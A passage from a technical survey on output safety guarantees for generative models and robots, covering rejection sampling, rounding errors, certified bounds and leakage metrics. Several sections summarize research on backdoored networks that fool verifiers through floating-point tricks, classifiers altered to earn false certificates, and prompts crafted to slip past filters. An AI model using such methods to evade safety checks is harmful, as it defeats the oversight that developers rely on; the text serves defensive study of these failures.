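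| Rejection sampling | Any region with a reliable checker | Yes | 1/α tries on average |
| GUARD | Any set of texts with a reliable checker | Yes | Extra training and some distortion |

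## What a guarantee of zero probability covers

A program with a hard output guarantee never produces a forbidden output, whatever the prompt, the random draw or the trained weights. Neither poor training nor a clever attacker can change that, as long as four premises hold:

1. The forbidden region has an exact definition.
2. The program can decide whether an output belongs to it.
3. The check or correction applies to the final output.
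4. The running code does what the mathematics describes.

### The formal region and the intended one

A joint limit easily meets the first two premises because the region is a range of angles, which the program checks by comparing two numbers. A banned string is almost as simple. "Harmful advice" has no such definition, so a developer has to substitute something a program can evaluate, such as a word list or a trained classifier. The guarantee then covers only the substitute. For example, a model that can never write "cyanide" can still refer to the substance by its formula, and it can't use the word to warn people about the cyanide in apricot kernels.

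Physical rules have a milder version of this problem. Soh and Lim define a forbidden action by what would happen if the robot carried it out, including at every moment of a longer movement. A real controller has only a model of the scene. If that model places the table two centimeters too low, the arm can hit the table even though the leakage into the formal region is zero.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) gives a token zero probability if adding it would bring the text's estimated value below a threshold c. The value of an unfinished text is the chance that the original model will complete it safely. With the true values, this method would give every unsafe text zero probability, because a finished text has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. But nobody knows the true values, so a classifier estimates them, and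 the model can still produce an unsafe text if the estimates never fall below c.

The estimate also affects their theorem on unnecessary interventions. If the filter used the true values and a threshold of 0.1, and the model answered safely 90 percent of the time on every prompt, the filter would disturb at most 1.2 percent of the safe answers. Einbinder and colleagues point out that this bound may fail for estimated values. They restore a guarantee by tuning the threshold on a separate set of safe answers, but it only limits the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs and doesn't limit the number of unsafe answers.

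Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. Under such assumptions, they also prove that in some settings no efficient filter can recognize harmful outputs. They add that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine, which is the case for a banned string.

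### When the checker makes mistakes

Rejection sampling has zero leakage if the checker is perfect. For an imperfect checker, Soh and Lim prove a simple bound. The program makes up to q tries, returns the first output that the checker accepts, and returns nothing if all q fail. If the checker accepts any given forbidden output with probability at most e, then

P(the program returns a forbidden output) ≤ q · e.

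If a forbidden output gets through on each try with probability at most e, and there are at most q tries, the probability that at least one gets through is at most qe. For e = 1/10,000 and q = 100, this bound is 1 percent.

The real risk is closer to this bound when the model proposes allowed outputs less often. Assuming the checker accepts every allowed output, if half the proposals are allowed, the program usually stops after a try or two, and the risk per request is about 0.01 percent. If only one proposal in a thousand is allowed, the risk per request is 0.95 percent. The program then returns an output for only about one request in ten, so about 9 percent of the returned outputs are forbidden.

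Long robot tasks can easily be this hard. If each of 20 steps has a 70 percent chance of leaving the goal reachable, a complete plan succeeds with probability 0.7²⁰, or 0.08 percent. To return a plan 95 percent of the time, the program needs about 3,750 tries. The bound is then 38 percent, and the actual risk is about 11 percent.

Soh and Lim recommend checking at intermediate points instead. If the checker can judge single steps with the same error rate, five tries per step are enough to finish 95 percent of the time. The total is then at most 100 tries, which brings the bound back to 1 percent.

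The error rate e must hold for every forbidden output, whatever happened on earlier tries. This is a strong requirement because an ordinary classifier either always accepts a particular output or always rejects it. If it accepts even one forbidden output, e is 1 and the bound is useless. An average error rate from a test set can replace e if the model's forbidden proposals are independent draws from the same distribution as the forbidden outputs in the test. That condition fails when a user, or the training process, searches for outputs that fool the checker.

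### What happens after the check

An output that passes a correct check can become forbidden through later processing. Compressing an image changes its pixel values, and two messages that each pass a filter can form a banned string when a program joins them. A check that tests only some points can also miss a violation, as when a robot passes at ten points along its route but hits a post between two of them.

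Rounding a number to store it can break a guarantee. Suppose a joint may turn by at most 0.1 radians, and a program computes the angle with 64 bits, clips it to 0.1 and stores it with 32 bits. The nearest 32-bit number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so every output clipped to 0.1 is stored as a value over the limit. If clipping puts 4 percent of outputs exactly at the limit, the formal leakage is 4 percent, even though an excess of 1.5 billionths of a radian makes no practical difference to the robot.

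The remedy is to set the limit slightly inside the allowed range, or to check the stored number itself, since comparing two stored numbers involves no rounding. The program should accept only numbers within the limit, rather than reject numbers above it. Computers represent an undefined result with a special code that counts as neither above nor below any number, so it would pass a test that only rejects numbers above the limit.

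### Zeros that nobody chose

The impossibility results assume a latent that can take any real value. A computer's random numbers take only finitely many values, so some regions get a probability of exactly zero by accident.

The Box–Muller method turns two random numbers u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1 into two Gaussian numbers:

r = √(−2 ln u₀), n₀ = r · sin(2πu₁), n₁ = r · cos(2πu₁).

Howes and Thomas, in *Efficient Random Number Generation and Application Using CUDA*, recommend it for graphics processors because it needs no loops or branches. Their code obtains u₀ by dividing a random 32-bit integer by 2³². The smallest positive u₀ is therefore 2⁻³², and r is at most √(64 ln 2) = 6.66. (An integer of zero would make r infinite, so a program has to exclude it.)

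This sampler never produces a number more than 6.66 from zero, which a true Gaussian does about once in 37 billion draws. If the generator squares its latent, no output exceeds 44.4, so the interval from 100 to 121 has probability zero instead of the tiny positive probability it would have with a true Gaussian latent.

Using more bits moves the limit outward, to 9.42 for 64-bit integers, but doesn't remove it. cp4space's *Training a random Gaussian generator* considers samplers that compute each Gaussian number from a single 64-bit number. Any value that such a sampler can produce has a probability of at least 2⁻⁶⁴. In 2⁸⁰ draws, a true Gaussian would land outside the range from −9.5 to 9.5 about 2,537 times, while the sampler would do so either tens of thousands of times or never.

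Almost all combinations of latents are missing too, so they have probability zero. A small color image needs 3,072 Gaussian numbers, and 3,072 32-bit integers can form 2⁹⁸³⁰⁴ combinations. Howes and Thomas's generator computes its whole sequence from four stored 32-bit numbers, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different sequences.

Small softmax probabilities can also round to zero, sometimes on one machine but not another. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that some systems replace positive numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ with zero. One machine would therefore store a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ as a positive number and another as zero.

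Rounding in the step that picks a token can give more tokens zero probability. A common method draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in vocabulary order, and picks the first token that brings the sum above the random number. Just below 1, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the sum has reached 0.9, adding a token's probability of 10⁻⁹ leaves it unchanged, so the program can never pick that token. The program could pick the same token if it came first in the vocabulary.

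A developer can't rely on such zeros for safety, because they change with the number format, the hardware and even the order of the vocabulary. They also tend to affect outputs that were already extremely rare. Rounding leaves the 8 percent leakage of the linear generator g(z) = 10z almost unchanged, because the latents responsible are close to zero, where the sampler works normally. Limiting the latent can be a good idea, but the developer should choose the limit and state it.

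### Where the code departs from the proof

Rounding can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer that works from left to right with 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. If it subtracts before adding, it gets 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

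Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used the difference between exact and computer arithmetic to fool neural network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a classifier gives the same label to all inputs near a given one. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but switch to harmful behavior when they detect a particular order or precision of operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including those that account for their own rounding errors, because they all analyze the network in exact arithmetic rather than as it runs on a computer.

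Murray examined how much rounding matters for a verifier with a formal proof of correctness. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates only for tiny changes to the input. For the handwritten-digit classifier, these changes were about a millionth of the usual size or less. The search found no false certificates for test images at the usual sizes.

Murray then altered the classifier of handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit in one layer and subtracting the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding partly erases the small differences that carry the signal. The altered classifier was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the verifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of color photographs,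 at least 7.9 percent of the certificates were false.

A verifier can avoid this by computing a separate bound on the rounding error, as Murray's does. A proof assistant checked the theory behind Murray's verifier, but a separate Python program issues the certificates and has not been formally proved correct, so a smaller gap remains between the mathematics and the code.

Exact exclusion is easier to guarantee when it depends on a simple last operation. A token mask works regardless of rounding errors in the logits, whereas a proof that the network itself never produces a forbidden output has to account for every operation in the network.

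Finite steps cause larger errors than rounding. Suppose the allowed set is a disc of radius 1, and a point on its edge moves along the edge at speed 1. In continuous time, it stays on the edge. A solver that takes steps of length h moves it in straight lines, and each step multiplies its distance from the center by √(1 + h²). After one lap in 100 steps, the point is 1.22 from the center. With 1,000 steps, it is still 1.02 from the center.

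Gadginmath and colleagues avoid part of this problem by proving their barrier theorem directly for finite steps, but the error of their straight-line approximation remains. For a sampler without noise, halving the step length cuts the error per step to about a quarter. With noise, it only halves the error, because random movements shrink more slowly than the step length. Halving the step length also doubles the number of steps, so the worst-case sum of the errors halves without noise but doesn't shrink with it. Using smaller steps is therefore not enough to prove that a noisy sampler is safe, though the method's built-in margin may absorb the errors in practice.

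### A certified upper bound

A developer who cannot guarantee zero probability may still be able to prove that a forbidden output is very unlikely. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) does this for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. It calls a model certified for a text y at level ε if no prompt can make the model write y with probability above ε. A domain certificate at level ε requires this for every text in the forbidden set.

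Their method, VALID, uses two language models. L is a capable general model that answers the prompt. G is a small guide model that has learned only from texts on the permitted topic and never sees the prompt. The program draws an answer y of N tokens from L and accepts it if

L(y | prompt) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y),

where k is a number that the developer chooses. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

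The bound follows in two steps. If y fails the test for some prompt, the program never returns it for that prompt. If y passes, each try produces it with probability L(y | prompt), which the test limits to 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). Over T tries,

P(y | prompt) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y).

The right side doesn't contain the prompt, so the bound holds for all prompts, including ones an attacker designs. But the proof requires the program to use the same probabilities in the test as it uses to draw the answer, including any temperature setting.

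For example, let k = 5 and T = 1. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 0.001, the bound is (32 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If the guide gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 0.1, the bound is above 1, so it places no limit on that answer.

Under this test, the program rejects the forbidden answer if a prompt makes L very likely to write it. An attacker therefore has to find a prompt that makes the answer likely, but not so likely that the program rejects it, and even then the answer's probability can't exceed the bound.

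The bound never reaches zero because the guide, G, is a language model with a softmax, which gives every text a positive probability. Emde and colleagues show that the bound would be zero with an ideal guide that gives every forbidden text zero probability.

The tests of VALID used Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that VALID would reject 10 percent of the on-topic texts, 95 percent of the off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three tests. For the medical chatbot, certifying every off-topic test answer at 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15 percent of the on-topic answers.

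They also measured the cost on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe":

| Certified level for off-topic test answers | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A question counts as correct here if L chooses the right short answer and the program accepts the dataset's long answer. The scores therefore don't measure how often the program would accept answers that L writes itself.

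The main limitation is that each bound covers a single text. Emde and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that handles ten requests a second, whose developer can tolerate one answer a year from a set of forbidden texts. They recommend a level of about 10⁻⁹, at which each text can appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. But if the set contains a thousand texts, the certificate allows about 300 forbidden answers a year.

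They consider the sum over all forbidden texts intractable and certify a finite test set instead. But for texts of a single length N, the sum is simply T · 2ᵏᴺ times the probability that the guide writes a forbidden text of that length. With k = 5 and N = 20, 2ᵏᴺ is about 10³⁰, so the sum is useful only if the guide writes such texts less than once in 10³⁰ attempts, and no feasible amount of sampling could confirm that.

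Replacing 2ᵏᴺ with a fixed threshold would give a much tighter bound for the whole set, but the program would then reject most long answers. If L gives each token twice the probability that G does, the ratio of their probabilities for a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰.

The bound holds against every attacker because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, but this also limits what the guide can exclude. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing tax returns and a bad one to a question about how often to shower, but a guide for a tax chatbot treats it the same in both cases. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. A medical chatbot with a strong certificate against tax advice may therefore still give the wrong dose of a medicine.

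## Which quantity to report as leakage

A developer who can't give a forbidden region exactly zero probability has to report how much probability remains there. One percentage is often not enough, because a model that produces forbidden outputs less frequently may produce worse ones.

### Two models and a kitchen island

Suppose a robot has to pass a kitchen island 2 meters wide. The output x is the robot's sideways position in meters from the middle of the island, so the forbidden region F is the open interval from −1 to 1. The models should reproduce a target distribution that is uniform over the positions between 1 and 3 meters from the middle, on both sides.

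Model A matches the target except near the edges of the island. The target has 2 percent of its probability within 4 cm of an edge, and model A spreads this evenly over the 4 cm on each side of the edge, so 1 percent of its probability ends up inside the island. Model B draws from the target 99.9 percent of the time. The other 0.1 percent of the time, it sends the robot to a random point within 10 cm of the middle of the island.

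Three quantities describe these errors:

- The leakage is P(X ∈ F).
- The margin probability at width w is the probability that X is allowed but lies within w of F.
- The average depth of violation is the expected distance from X to the nearest allowed output, which is zero when X itself is allowed.

| Quantity | Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Margin probability, w = 4 cm | 2% | 1% | 2% |
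| Margin probability, w = 10 cm | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Average depth, all outputs | 0 | 0.2 mm | 0.95 mm |
| Average depth, forbidden outputs only | none | 2 cm | 95 cm |

Model B looks ten times better by leakage and almost five times worse by average depth. Leakage is the right measure if a scrape is as bad as a crash, but average depth is better if the damage grows with depth.

The margin probability is misleading by itself. Model A has less probability just outside the island than the target does, but only because some of that probability has crossed the edge into the island. If a developer projected model A's forbidden outputs to the nearest edge, its margin probability would stay above 1 percent however small the margin width w became, while the target's would shrink to zero. Comparing several widths therefore reveals outputs that pile up at the boundary.

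For text, how much an output reveals can take the place of depth in meters. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) scores each answer from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals everything). It then bounds the probability that the score exceeds a chosen level, as well as the score's mean and standard deviation. For use during development, it adds twice the standard deviation to the mean, which gives more weight to rare but severe failures. If the depth in meters serves as the score, this sum is 0.005 for model A and 0.061 for model B, so model B now looks about thirteen times worse.

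### Average and worst case over prompts

For a model that takes prompts, each prompt has its own leakage. The average leakage depends on how often users send each prompt. The worst-case leakage is the highest leakage of any prompt (strictly, the supremum).

Suppose that model A leaks, meaning it produces a forbidden output, 1 percent of the time after every prompt, while model B always leaks after one prompt in a thousand and never after the others. Average leakage is 1 percent for model A and 0.1 percent for model B, but worst-case leakage is 1 percent for model A and 100 percent for model B. An attacker who knows a bad prompt can make model B leak every time.

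Jones and colleagues use three summaries for a deployment with n prompts. The worst-query risk is the highest leakage among those prompts. The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose leakage exceeds a threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one forbidden output if the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ),

where hᵢ is the leakage for prompt i. With a threshold of 50 percent, the behavior frequency is zero for model A and 0.1 percent for model B. Over a thousand random prompts, the aggregate risk is over 99.99 percent for model A and averages 63 percent for model B. A tester who tries only a hundred random prompts will miss model B's bad prompts nine times out of ten.

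Users can also send the same prompt repeatedly. *Leak@k* measures the expected worst leakage among k answers to one prompt and recommends checking how this value grows with k. For model A, the probability of at least one forbidden output rises from 1 percent for one try to 63 percent for a hundred. For model B, the probability averaged over prompts stays at 0.1 percent, because repeating a prompt changes nothing.

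### Why common divergences mislead

Developers usually train and compare models with divergences such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q). It is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over draws x from p, so its value depends on which distribution comes first.

| Divergence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL(model‖target) | infinite | infinite |
| KL(target‖model) | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0043 | 0.00035 |
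| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Wasserstein | 0.4 mm | 1.95 mm |

KL(model‖target) is infinite whenever the target gives the forbidden region zero probability and the model doesn't, so it is the same for a leakage of one in a billion as for a leakage of one half. It is also unstable. If the target had a probability of 10⁻¹² spread over the 20 cm where model B crashes, model B's KL would drop from infinity to 0.02.

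If the target gives the forbidden region zero probability, a finite value proves that the leakage is zero. Emde and colleagues base their certificates on a stricter, related measure, the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio of the model's probability to the target's. If it is at most k, the model gives no region more than eᵏ times its probability under the target. This bound is still informative when the target gives the forbidden region a small probability.

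In the other direction, if the target has no probability in F and the model's leakage is h, then

KL(target‖model) = −ln(1 − h) + KL(target‖allowed part).

The "allowed part" is the model's distribution after removing forbidden outputs and rescaling. The last term is never negative, and it is zero for model B, whose allowed outputs have the right proportions. A leakage of 0.001 adds only 0.001 to the divergence. Maximum likelihood training minimizes this divergence, so removing a small leakage barely improves the training objective.

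*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives an example with a million equally likely allowed outputs and 10,000 forbidden ones. If a model moves 1 percent of the probability to the forbidden outputs, the average log probability of the data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, yet each forbidden output becomes slightly more likely than any allowed one. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a more extreme mixture of 1 percent good model and 99 percent noise. The mixture's log-likelihood is at most ln 100 = 4.61 below the good model's, while the log-likelihoods of different models of small color images can differ by thousands.

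Leaving out part of the data, by contrast, makes KL(target‖model) infinite. Zhang and colleagues note that maximum likelihood therefore favors models that spread too widely. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to the robot's target positions by maximum likelihood is centered on the island and has a leakage of 37 percent. A narrower Gaussian over the left side, with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.58, has a leakage of only 4 percent. But the wide Gaussian's average log density is −2.2 and the narrow one's is −12.9, so maximum likelihood strongly favors the wide one, even though it leaks about nine times as much.

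Total variation is never smaller than the leakage, but it can be much larger because it also counts errors among the allowed outputs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their equal mixture. It stays finite, and for a model like B it is about 0.35 times the leakage when the leakage is small.

The Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move, ranks model A above model B even though model A leaks ten times as much, because model A's forbidden outputs lie close to where they should be. The average depth is never greater than the Wasserstein distance, because all forbidden probability must move at least to the edge. The probability of a violation deeper than t is therefore at most the Wasserstein distance divided by t. Model A's distance of 0.4 mm guarantees that at most 0.08 percent of its outputs are more than 50 cm inside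 the island, but it barely limits how often scrapes occur.

In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) give an example where the difference is as large as possible. The target is uniform along a line segment in the plane, and the model produces the same segment shifted sideways by θ. For any nonzero θ, the Wasserstein distance is θ, while the total variation is 1 and both KL divergences are infinite. They recommend the Wasserstein distance for training because it falls smoothly as the segments approach each other, which gives the optimizer a direction to move in. But if only the exact segment is allowed, a model that is 1 mm off has a leakage of 100 percent and a Wasserstein distance of 1 mm.

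### Precision, recall and coverage

A third model, C, always passes the island on the left, where it matches the target. Its leakage, average depth and worst case are all zero, but it never uses half of the allowed positions. A language model that refuses every request has zero leakage in the same way.

Precision and recall separate these two kinds of failure. Precision is the probability the model assigns to the target's support, and recall is the probability the target assigns to the model's support.

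| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 100% |
| B | 99.9% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 50% |

In this example, one minus the precision equals the leakage. That isn't true in general, because some allowed outputs may lie outside the target's support. For instance, a robot path that passes 4 meters from the middle of the island is allowed but lies outside this target's support, so generating it would lower the precision without adding to the leakage.

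Precision and recall can also both be perfect for a poor model. A model that passes on the left 99 percent of the time and on the right 1 percent of the time has the same support as the target, so it scores 100 percent on both. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a curve of precision and recall pairs. Each pair describes how much of each distribution a common part can account for. Where precision and recall are equal on the curve, both are one minus the total variation distance. For this model, that value is 51 percent.

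Usually nobody knows the supports, so evaluators estimate them from samples. In the most common method, they draw a ball around each real example, extending to its k-th nearest real neighbor, and count a generated output as realistic if it falls in any ball. Tanielian and colleagues prove that the fraction of outputs counted as realistic converges to the true precision if the densities are smooth and bounded away from zero, and if k grows with the sample size at a suitable rate. In practice, evaluators often fix k at a small number such as 5.

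The balls extend past the island's edge, so they can hide shallow violations. With a thousand real positions and k = 5, the balls nearest the island reach about 1.6 cm into it on average and hide about 40 percent of model A's violations, which are at most 4 cm deep. With only a hundred real positions, the balls reach about 16 cm into the island and usually hide all of model A's violations.

One bad data point can distort precision more. If the reference data include one position mistakenly recorded in the middle of the island, its fifth-nearest neighbor is more than a meter away, so its ball covers the whole island. Models A and B then both get a precision of 100 percent.

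Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed a measure called density, which counts how many balls contain each generated output, so a single large ball matters less. But outputs in many balls can then compensate for bad ones. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give an example where density is still at its ideal value of 1 although one of the three outputs is bad. They cap each output's score at 1, which lowers the result to 2/3, and shrink large balls to the median radius. In the island example, this would reduce the mistaken ball's radius to about 1 cm.

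*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of such measures on simple artificial distributions. Every measure failed many of the tests, and the paper concludes that none can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. All of them failed a test in which the real and generated data differed greatly in one coordinate and not at all in many others. A joint limit creates this situation, because a violation may affect one angle among many numbers. When a program can check the limit directly, there is no reason to estimate leakage from nearest neighbors.

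These measures are more useful for coverage, which a rule for forbidden outputs doesn't measure. If the allowed outputs fall into known groups, counting the outputs in each group is even simpler. The counts would show equal shares on the left and right for models A and B, and a missing right side for model C.

When a model gives less probability to forbidden outputs, it must give more to other outputs. Bhosale and colleagues therefore divide all outputs into hallucinated ones, near-copies of training examples, and new valid ones, and report all three shares to show whether a drop in hallucinations came from memorization.

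### Distance and coordinates

Measuring leakage requires only a rule that separates forbidden outputs from allowed ones. Margin probability, depth and nearest-neighbor precision also require a distance, and the choice of distance can change the result completely.

For images, the simplest choice is the distance between pixel values. Theis and colleagues shifted small photographs by a few pixels and looked for the nearest training image. A barely visible shift of two pixels was enough to make a different image the nearest. Pixel distance can therefore overstate a harmless change, and it can also understate a forbidden detail that affects few pixels, such as a sixth finger.

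Evaluators more often compare features computed by a neural network. These are less sensitive to small shifts, but the network may give an allowed and a forbidden image almost the same features if it wasn't trained to distinguish them. Räisä and colleagues point out that the network's design and training also become part of the measurement. For text, "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by only one word, but the second may be a dangerous overdose. A margin based on shared words would place them close together, so a developer who cares about harm needs a distance based on meaning. Measuring that distance usually requires human ratings or another model.

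Density has a related problem because it depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density model doesn't by itself identify anomalies, since changing the coordinates can alter which outputs have high density.

If a program stores the robot's position as s = x³ instead of x, the change is invertible and the island still runs from −1 to 1. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of s is the density of x divided by 3x².

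| Model B | In meters (x) | After the change (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Density at the edge, allowed side | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Average density where it crashes | 0.005 | 0.5 |

In meters, the crashes have a much lower density than any allowed output the model produces. After the change, the crashes have a higher density than all of those outputs. The leakage stays the same because the change only relabels the outputs.

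This also affects definitions of leakage that use a density threshold. Bhosale and colleagues count an output as hallucinated if the data density there is at most ε. With ε = 0.05, the target has no hallucinated outputs in meters, but after the change about 85 percent of its own outputs count as hallucinated. Setting ε = 0 avoids this problem, since points outside the support stay outside it, as Zhang and colleagues note. A developer who needs a positive threshold should fix the coordinates and state them.

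### A minimal report

A useful report on leakage needs six items:

1. The exact forbidden region, and the program or people who decide whether an output belongs to it. Without this, nobody can compare two leakage figures or tell whether the rule covers the harm that matters.
2. The leakage of the final output, with an uncertainty range and the sampling settings. A different temperature or number of sampling steps defines a different distribution, and later rounding can move outputs across the boundary.
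3. The probability of violations deeper than a few stated levels, in units that relate to harm. For example, 0.5 percent of model A's outputs are more than 2 cm inside the island and none are more than 4 cm inside, while model B has 0.1 percent more than 50 cm inside. An average depth alone would not distinguish frequent scrapes from rare crashes.
4. The margin probability at several widths, next to the same figures for real data. This reveals outputs that pile up at the boundary, where a small error in carrying out a movement can turn an allowed output into a forbidden one.
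5. For prompted models, the average leakage over a stated set of prompts and the highest leakage found for any one prompt, with a description of the search. Unless it comes with a proof, the highest value found is only a lower limit on the true worst case, since a better search might find a worse prompt.
6. Coverage of the allowed outputs, including the share of requests that the model refuses and the share of outputs that nearly copy training examples. Otherwise model C, which never passes on the right, would look like the best of the three.

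A developer can leave out depth and margin if no meaningful distance exists, as with a list of banned strings. The developer can also report a divergence as a measure of overall fit, but it can't replace any of the other items.

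## Estimating very small leakage

The simplest way to estimate a model's leakage is to generate many outputs at fixed sampling settings and count the forbidden ones. This works well if the leakage is 1 percent, but if it's one in a billion, almost every test of practical size will find none. The tester then has to know what they can conclude from finding none, and how to search where violations are more likely.

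### Counting violations

If the leakage is h, the probability that n independent outputs contain no violation is (1 − h)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 percent when h is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. So after n clean outputs, the 95 percent upper bound on the leakage is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who haven't seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They credit the rule to Hanley and use it when there are more than 30 patients.

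If a model produces a million outputs without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate is about three in a million at 95 percent confidence. A billion further outputs could therefore still include about 3,000 violations. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion outputs without a violation, or nearly seven billion for 99.9 percent confidence.

The rule assumes independent draws. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 random prompts to a language model and samples 1,000 answers to each. If some prompts always produce a forbidden answer, the million outputs give only 1,000 independent chances to find one of these prompts. The rule then bounds their share at 0.3 percent, not three in a million, when no forbidden answer appears.

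The 95 percent means that a model with leakage above 3/n would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. To calculate the probability that a particular model leaks less than 3/n, a tester also needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believed before the test. With a uniform prior, a tester who sees a million clean outputs should expect 1,000 violations in the next billion. With Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that favors values near zero and one, the expected number is 500. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such "noninformative" priors can conflict, and recommends using whatever real information is available. It also warns that using a cautious upper bound in a later decision can lead to a worse choice. For example, suppose an old controller is known to leak two times in a million, and a new one has just produced a million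 clean outputs. The new controller's upper bound is three in a million, which is higher than the old one's known rate, but with a uniform prior there is an 86 percent probability that the new controller is safer.

If the test finds k violations in n outputs, the estimated leakage is k/n, with a relative standard error of about 1/√k. Reducing that error to 10 percent requires about 100 violations. If the leakage is one in a billion, finding that many requires testing about 100 billion outputs.

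### Detector error

So far we have assumed that the tester recognizes every violation. A real detector sometimes also flags allowed outputs, and when violations are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose the true leakage is 1 in 100,000 and the detector catches every violation but also flags 1 in 1,000 allowed outputs. A million outputs would then produce about 10 violations and 1,000 false alarms, so about 99 percent of the flagged outputs would be allowed.

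If the detector's error rates are known, simple arithmetic corrects for them. Let s be the share of forbidden outputs that the detector flags, and f the share of allowed outputs that it flags. The overall share of flagged outputs is

r = s · h + f · (1 − h), so h = (r − f)/(s − f).

In the example, r is 0.00101 and f is 0.001, which gives an h of 0.00001. In a million outputs, leakage at that rate adds only about 10 flagged outputs, but the total number flagged varies by about 32 from test to test. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of h takes about a billion outputs, compared with 10 million for a perfect detector.

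The correction also fails if f is slightly wrong. If the tester uses f = 0.00102, the estimated leakage is negative. Knowing f to within one in a million requires testing the detector on about a billion examples that are certainly allowed. These must resemble the model's own outputs, because a detector that rarely errs on ordinary photographs may err more often on generated ones.

Having people check the flagged outputs is usually better. Bhosale and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to check 100 generated images of hands by eye. At that speed, checking the 1,010 flagged images in the example would take about two hours, while checking all one million would take 2,000 hours.

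Checking flagged outputs removes false alarms but doesn't find violations the detector missed. If reviewers also check 10,000 unflagged outputs and find no violations, the 3/n rule still gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the missed leakage, thirty times the leakage they set out to measure. Testers can estimate the detector's sensitivity s by running it on known violations, but these may be easier to recognize than the ones it misses in practice. If no output is flagged, the upper bound becomes 3/(s·n), which is too large to be useful if s is near zero for some kind of violation.

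### Sampling where violations are likelier

Importance sampling draws latents from a different distribution that produces more violations, then corrects for the change. If p is the density of the usual latent distribution and q that of the new one, a forbidden output from latent z gets weight p(z)/q(z), and an allowed output gets zero. The average of these weights over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the leakage, as long as the new distribution can produce every latent that leads to a violation.

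The squaring generator with outputs between 100 and 121 forbidden has a leakage of 1.5 × 10⁻²³. If a program draws latents from a Gaussian centered at 10 instead of 0, about a third of them give a forbidden output. Ten thousand such draws give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percent. Direct sampling would need more than 10²⁴ draws to reach a standard error of 10 percent.

That estimate, 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, is half the true leakage because latents between −11 and −10 also give forbidden outputs, and the program almost never draws one. Repeating the run gives the same answer with the same small apparent error. Drawing half the latents around −10 fixes the estimate here, but for a large network, the number of separate groups of latents that lead to violations may be unknown.

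Importance sampling is also harder when the latent is large. Suppose a small color image needs 3,072 Gaussian numbers, and the proposal makes each one's distribution 10 percent wider. The weights then have a variance of about 10²⁰, so a few draws dominate the average. A good proposal therefore changes only the few directions that affect leakage.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

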